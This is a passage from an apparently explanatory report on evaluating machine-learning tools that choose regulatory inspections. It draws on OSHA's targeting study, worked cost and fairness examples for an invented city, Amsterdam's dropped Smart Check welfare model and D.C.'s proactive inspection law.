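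| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Injury rate two years earlier (actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the past four years | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest estimated effect of an inspection | 2.2 |

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), by the same researchers, reports that the best alternative could have prevented up to 16,000 more injuries over the decade. But the simple four-year rule achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement without a model.

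Choosing inspections by their predicted effect worked hardly better than choosing them by predicted injuries. One likely reason is that if inspections prevent the same share of injuries everywhere, such as 9%, they prevent the most injuries at the workplaces that have the most. Effects are also harder to estimate than injuries. In a check on the 2007–2010 lists, Johnson and colleagues found that inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries did slightly better than inspecting those with the largest estimated effects, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. An agency that has no records of inspections assigned by lottery could therefore start by predicting harm.

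These gains are estimates, since OSHA never used the other rules to choose inspections. Those rules appear to rank workplaces by their number of injuries, whereas OSHA used injuries per worker. Ranking by number favours large workplaces, where inspections probably take longer, so the gain per inspector hour may be smaller.

The study also looked for deterrence. Workplaces just above the cut-off for a list were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. Among workplaces that inspectors didn't visit, injuries were about the same on both sides, and the most precise version of this test rules out a fall in injuries of more than about 4%. However, managers had little chance to respond to the threat, because OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cut-offs usually changed from year to year. An agency that publishes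 its risk scores might see more deterrence at the top of the list, and less care from owners who learn they are at the bottom. Inspections may also influence a firm's other sites or its neighbours, which *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* sets out to measure with the same lottery.

OSHA still selects workplaces by their reported injury and illness rates. AGC News' *Workplaces with Highest Injury and Illness Rates Targeted for Enforcement by OSHA* (2025) dates the programme's latest update to 20 May 2025. According to the law firm Ogletree, the main list now uses rates from 2023, the same two-year lag as in the study. Another list covers workplaces whose rates rose from 2021 to 2023. It uses several years of data, but it measures a trend rather than a long-run total.

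### The cost of an added finding

Few agencies have a lottery or a full record of injuries, so most will have to value findings directly. The simplest calculation is:

- cost per added finding = (yearly cost of the tool + any extra inspection costs) ÷ added findings per year

In the invented city, using the tool to choose the 200 visits that inspectors now choose by routine raises the number of serious violations found from 16 to 36. If the tool costs $60,000 a year, including the staff time needed to maintain its data, each of the 20 added findings costs $3,000.

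The tool's average cost per added violation can make it look like a better purchase than it is. Suppose a simple rule, such as visiting buildings with past violations, would cost $6,000 a year and find 28 violations, 12 more than the current routine. Those 12 would cost $500 each. The tool would find only 8 more than the rule and cost $54,000 more, or $6,750 each. The city could also spend the tool's $60,000 on inspectors. At $300 a visit, that would pay for 200 more inspections, which would find 16 violations at the current routine's hit rate and probably more if the simple rule chose the buildings.

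Weighting violations by severity can change the result again. Agencies often have severity categories they can use. The D.C. Department of Buildings, for example, gives owners 24 hours to correct a life-safety violation and 15 days for any other (*Get a Proactive Inspection At No Cost To Tenants*). Suppose the invented city counts a life-safety violation as 5 points and any other serious violation as 1.

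| 200 visits | Life-safety violations | Other serious violations | All | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine choice | 4 | 12 | 16 | 32 |
| Tool | 5 | 31 | 36 | 56 |
| Added by the tool | 1 | 19 | 20 | 24 |

The tool finds 125% more violations, but their point total is only 75% higher. If a life-safety violation counted for 15 points, in line with the D.C. deadlines, the gain in points would be 47%. The city should choose the weights before it sees the results, then report how much the results would change under other reasonable weights.

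Inspectors may also take longer to respond to complaints. Suppose the addresses the tool picks are scattered, so the 200 visits take more time and inspectors reach complaints two days later on average. Inspectors find 280 serious violations a year by following up complaints. If 56 of these are life-safety violations, the 280 are worth 504 points in total.

To compare the delay with the added findings, the city needs to estimate how long the added violations would otherwise have lasted. If the answer is 180 days:

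- danger avoided by added findings = 24 points × 180 days = 4,320 point-days
- danger added by delays = 504 points × 2 days = 1,008 point-days
- net gain = 3,312 point-days, at a cost of about $18 each

A delay of nine days would eliminate the gain. The result is just as sensitive to the 180-day assumption. If tenants would have reported half of the added violations (measured in points) within 30 days, the net gain would fall to 1,512 point-days, and each point-day would cost about $40. An evaluator can check the assumption by using later complaints and repair permits to estimate how long similar violations lasted at buildings that inspectors did not visit.

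### Who gets the visits and who waits

A tool can improve overall results while making some people worse off. An extra inspection can burden some recipients but serve others, such as tenants. In the *Statement of Monique Cobb*, the D.C. Attorney General's office asked that proactive inspections focus on Wards 5, 7 and 8 to protect the communities most at risk. Tenants in other wards might lose out if those visits replaced responses to their complaints. Children's Law Center (2025), which advocates for D.C. families, treats the ability to respond to all complaints as an initial measure of the department's success.

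An inspection can be expensive for owners. *Heterogeneous Enforcement* compares plants that OSHA fined with similar plants that it did not fine. It estimates that fines above $100 per worker reduced employment by about 1% and raised the probability of closure by 70%, while plants with low fines became less likely to close. Arnold Ventures reports no significant effect of inspections on businesses overall, but an average effect can hide such differences.

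Evaluators sometimes check fairness by comparing hit rates across groups. The reasoning is that if inspectors find violations equally often in two districts, they aren't visiting either without good cause. But suppose the invented city's tool makes its 200 visits like this:

| District | Visits | Serious violations found | Hit rate | Visits that find none | Unreported violations in the district | Share found |
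|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 150 | 27 | 18% | 123 | 180 | 15% |
| South | 50 | 9 | 18% | 41 | 540 | 2% |

The hit rates are identical, yet owners in North get three times as many fruitless visits, and tenants in South get far less help despite having three times as many unreported violations. A hit rate describes only the places that inspectors visit, so it cannot show whom the tool overlooked. Unequal hit rates don't prove unfair selection either. If a city visits every building with at least a 15% risk, the hit rate will be higher in a district where many of those buildings are far above 15%.

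The evaluator should therefore report four things for each area and type of household: visits per 1,000 homes, fruitless visits per 1,000 homes, the estimated share of problems that inspectors find, and the waiting time for complaints. The evaluator should count penalties separately, because they can be unequal even when visits are not, as New York's 2025 audit suggested.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

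Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check for effectiveness and fairness, then dropped it. The model selected welfare applications for investigators to examine, a job that caseworkers had been doing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding something wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

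The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than half of the training cases were "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The training data were therefore a clear case of selective labels.

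Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, obtained the model and had the city run tests on its confidential records. The results for the first version show that how fair the model appears depends heavily on the measure used.

| First version of the model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Hit rate among those flagged | 60.4% | 66.7% |
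| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was slightly harder on Dutch applicants when judged by hit rates, because a larger share of those it flagged had done nothing wrong. It was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other measures. A model generally cannot equalise all of these rates when the groups have different shares of incorrect applications. The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It gave some training cases more weight until the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants nearly disappeared. The model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

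In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the revised model. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

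Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that the model was no better than caseworkers, but the pilot was a poor test of this. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods says instead that the model fully replaced the old process, which left nothing to compare it with over the same months. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes enforcement staff checking the model's label, which is not an independent review. The comparison with caseworkers therefore seems to rest on their earlier results.

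The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, so the two methods were compared at different values of k. Hit rates usually fall as you move down a ranked list, so a model that flags more cases at about the same hit rate may be ranking them better. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold too low and could easily have raised it. That would have reduced the number of investigations and perhaps improved the hit rate, but no one tried it.

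Chance may also explain some of the new bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, making the rate 22% higher for women. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1 percentage point against men to 5 percentage points against women. The city could not tell from one short pilot whether the bias had truly reversed.

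People involved in the pilot drew opposite lessons from it. Paul de Koning, its manager, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant returning to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Critics thought a better model would not have helped. In 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had called the experiment disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that balancing errors by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off. He suggested looking for people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, asked what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to contact people in person.

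The city's decision to stop was defensible because the pilot produced no good evidence of a benefit to weigh against the risk of harm. But the decision is not evidence that caseworkers were fairer or more accurate than the model. The register now lists Smart Check as "out of use", but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim that the model judges applications better than staff do, and it includes no results from the pilot.

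### D.C.'s unfunded reporting law

A city council can require an evaluation by law. The D.C. Council's *Proactive Inspection Program Act of 2024* requires the Department of Buildings to use an algorithm to sort rental properties with three or more homes into two tiers. Inspectors would visit Tier 1 properties at least every two years and Tier 2 properties at least every six. Within 90 days of the law taking effect, the department would have to report on the algorithm's "efficacy", including its accuracy, precision, recall, F1 score, area under the ROC curve and Brier score.

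The formulas for the F1 score and the Brier score are:

- F1 score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- Brier score = the average of (predicted probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 for none

Neither the F1 score nor the Brier score shows whether a tool improves on current practice. In the invented city, the tool's F1 score rises from 0.13 for its top 200 buildings to 0.25 for its top 1,000, mainly because more visits increase recall. Predicting a 10% risk for every building would give a Brier score of 0.09, close to the perfect score of 0, without ranking any buildings.

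The law does not require a comparison with current practice, complaint-based inspections or a simple rule. It also does not specify how the department should measure recall when it has not inspected every property. The 90-day deadline would leave little time to inspect the properties the algorithm chooses, so most of the statistics would have to come from a back-test.

The law also requires yearly figures on inspections and violations, with proactive inspections listed separately by tier and ward. These figures would be more useful because inspectors would eventually visit every property in both tiers, so the department could compare the tiers' hit rates and learn what it finds at properties the algorithm rates as safe. The department would still have to allow for the 60 days' notice that the law requires before an inspection. Some owners would make repairs in that time, which would prevent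 harm but reduce the number of violations found. The algorithm may also take into account whether an area has many vulnerable residents. If the Council wants more inspections in such areas as a matter of policy, precision alone is the wrong test of the algorithm.

These requirements don't apply until the city funds them, and the D.C. Code marks every section of the D.C. Council's *Proactive Inspection of Multifamily Rental Housing* chapter "Not Funded". The Department of Buildings already runs proactive inspections using an algorithm it developed with Georgetown University. The algorithm uses factors such as a building's age and the landlord's past violations. Until the law is funded, the city can use an algorithm without having to produce the evaluation.

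### The report, the decision and later checks

A report that could support a decision would contain:

- the population, finding, capacity, period and current practice, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them
- total findings from current practice, the best simple rule and the tool, for the same inspector hours, with confidence intervals
- findings by severity, and any harm that the city records without an inspection, such as fires or injuries
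- the addresses that inspectors skipped or could not enter, for each method
- the yearly cost of the tool and any change in how long complaints wait
- visits, fruitless visits and waits for each area and type of household

The agency should also write down its decision rule before the trial. Suppose the invented city is willing to pay $5,000 to find one more serious violation. The tool costs $54,000 a year more than the simple rule, so it has to find at least 11 more. The city might commit to the following:

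- Adopt the tool if the best estimate is at least 11 more findings a year than the simple rule, the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, life-safety findings do not fall, and complaints wait no more than three extra days on average.
- If the tool fails, adopt the simple rule, provided it finds at least two more violations a year than current practice.
- Otherwise, keep current practice.

If the tool produced only 8 more findings than the simple rule, it would fail and the city would adopt the rule, even though the tool's hit rate was more than double that of routine visits.

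The rule should also include a final date and what the city will do if the evidence is still unclear by then. A trial with 80 visits to each list, like the one described earlier, has a margin of about 17 findings a year either way. Reliably detecting a gain of 11 would take about five trials of that size. A city that cannot wait that long could accept weaker evidence if it signs only a one-year contract that is cheap to end. It should decide this beforehand, because a team that has spent years on a model will nearly always see a reason to continue.

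After adoption, the agency should repeat the comparison with the simple rule every year, and whenever the vendor changes the model or a data source changes. Keeping a small share of inspections random makes this possible and helps explain any fall in the tool's hit rate. If the hit rate also falls at random addresses, violations are probably becoming less common, perhaps because owners have started making repairs. If it falls only on the tool's list, the ranking has probably got worse, or inspectors have already dealt with the worst buildings.

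Other checks need no extra inspections. Each quarter, the agency can track how many listed addresses inspectors skipped, how long complaints waited in each district, and whether people are filing fewer complaints. It should set limits for these figures as well, and name the official who must act when a figure crosses its limit. For example, it could suspend the tool if complaints wait more than the agreed three extra days for two quarters in a row.
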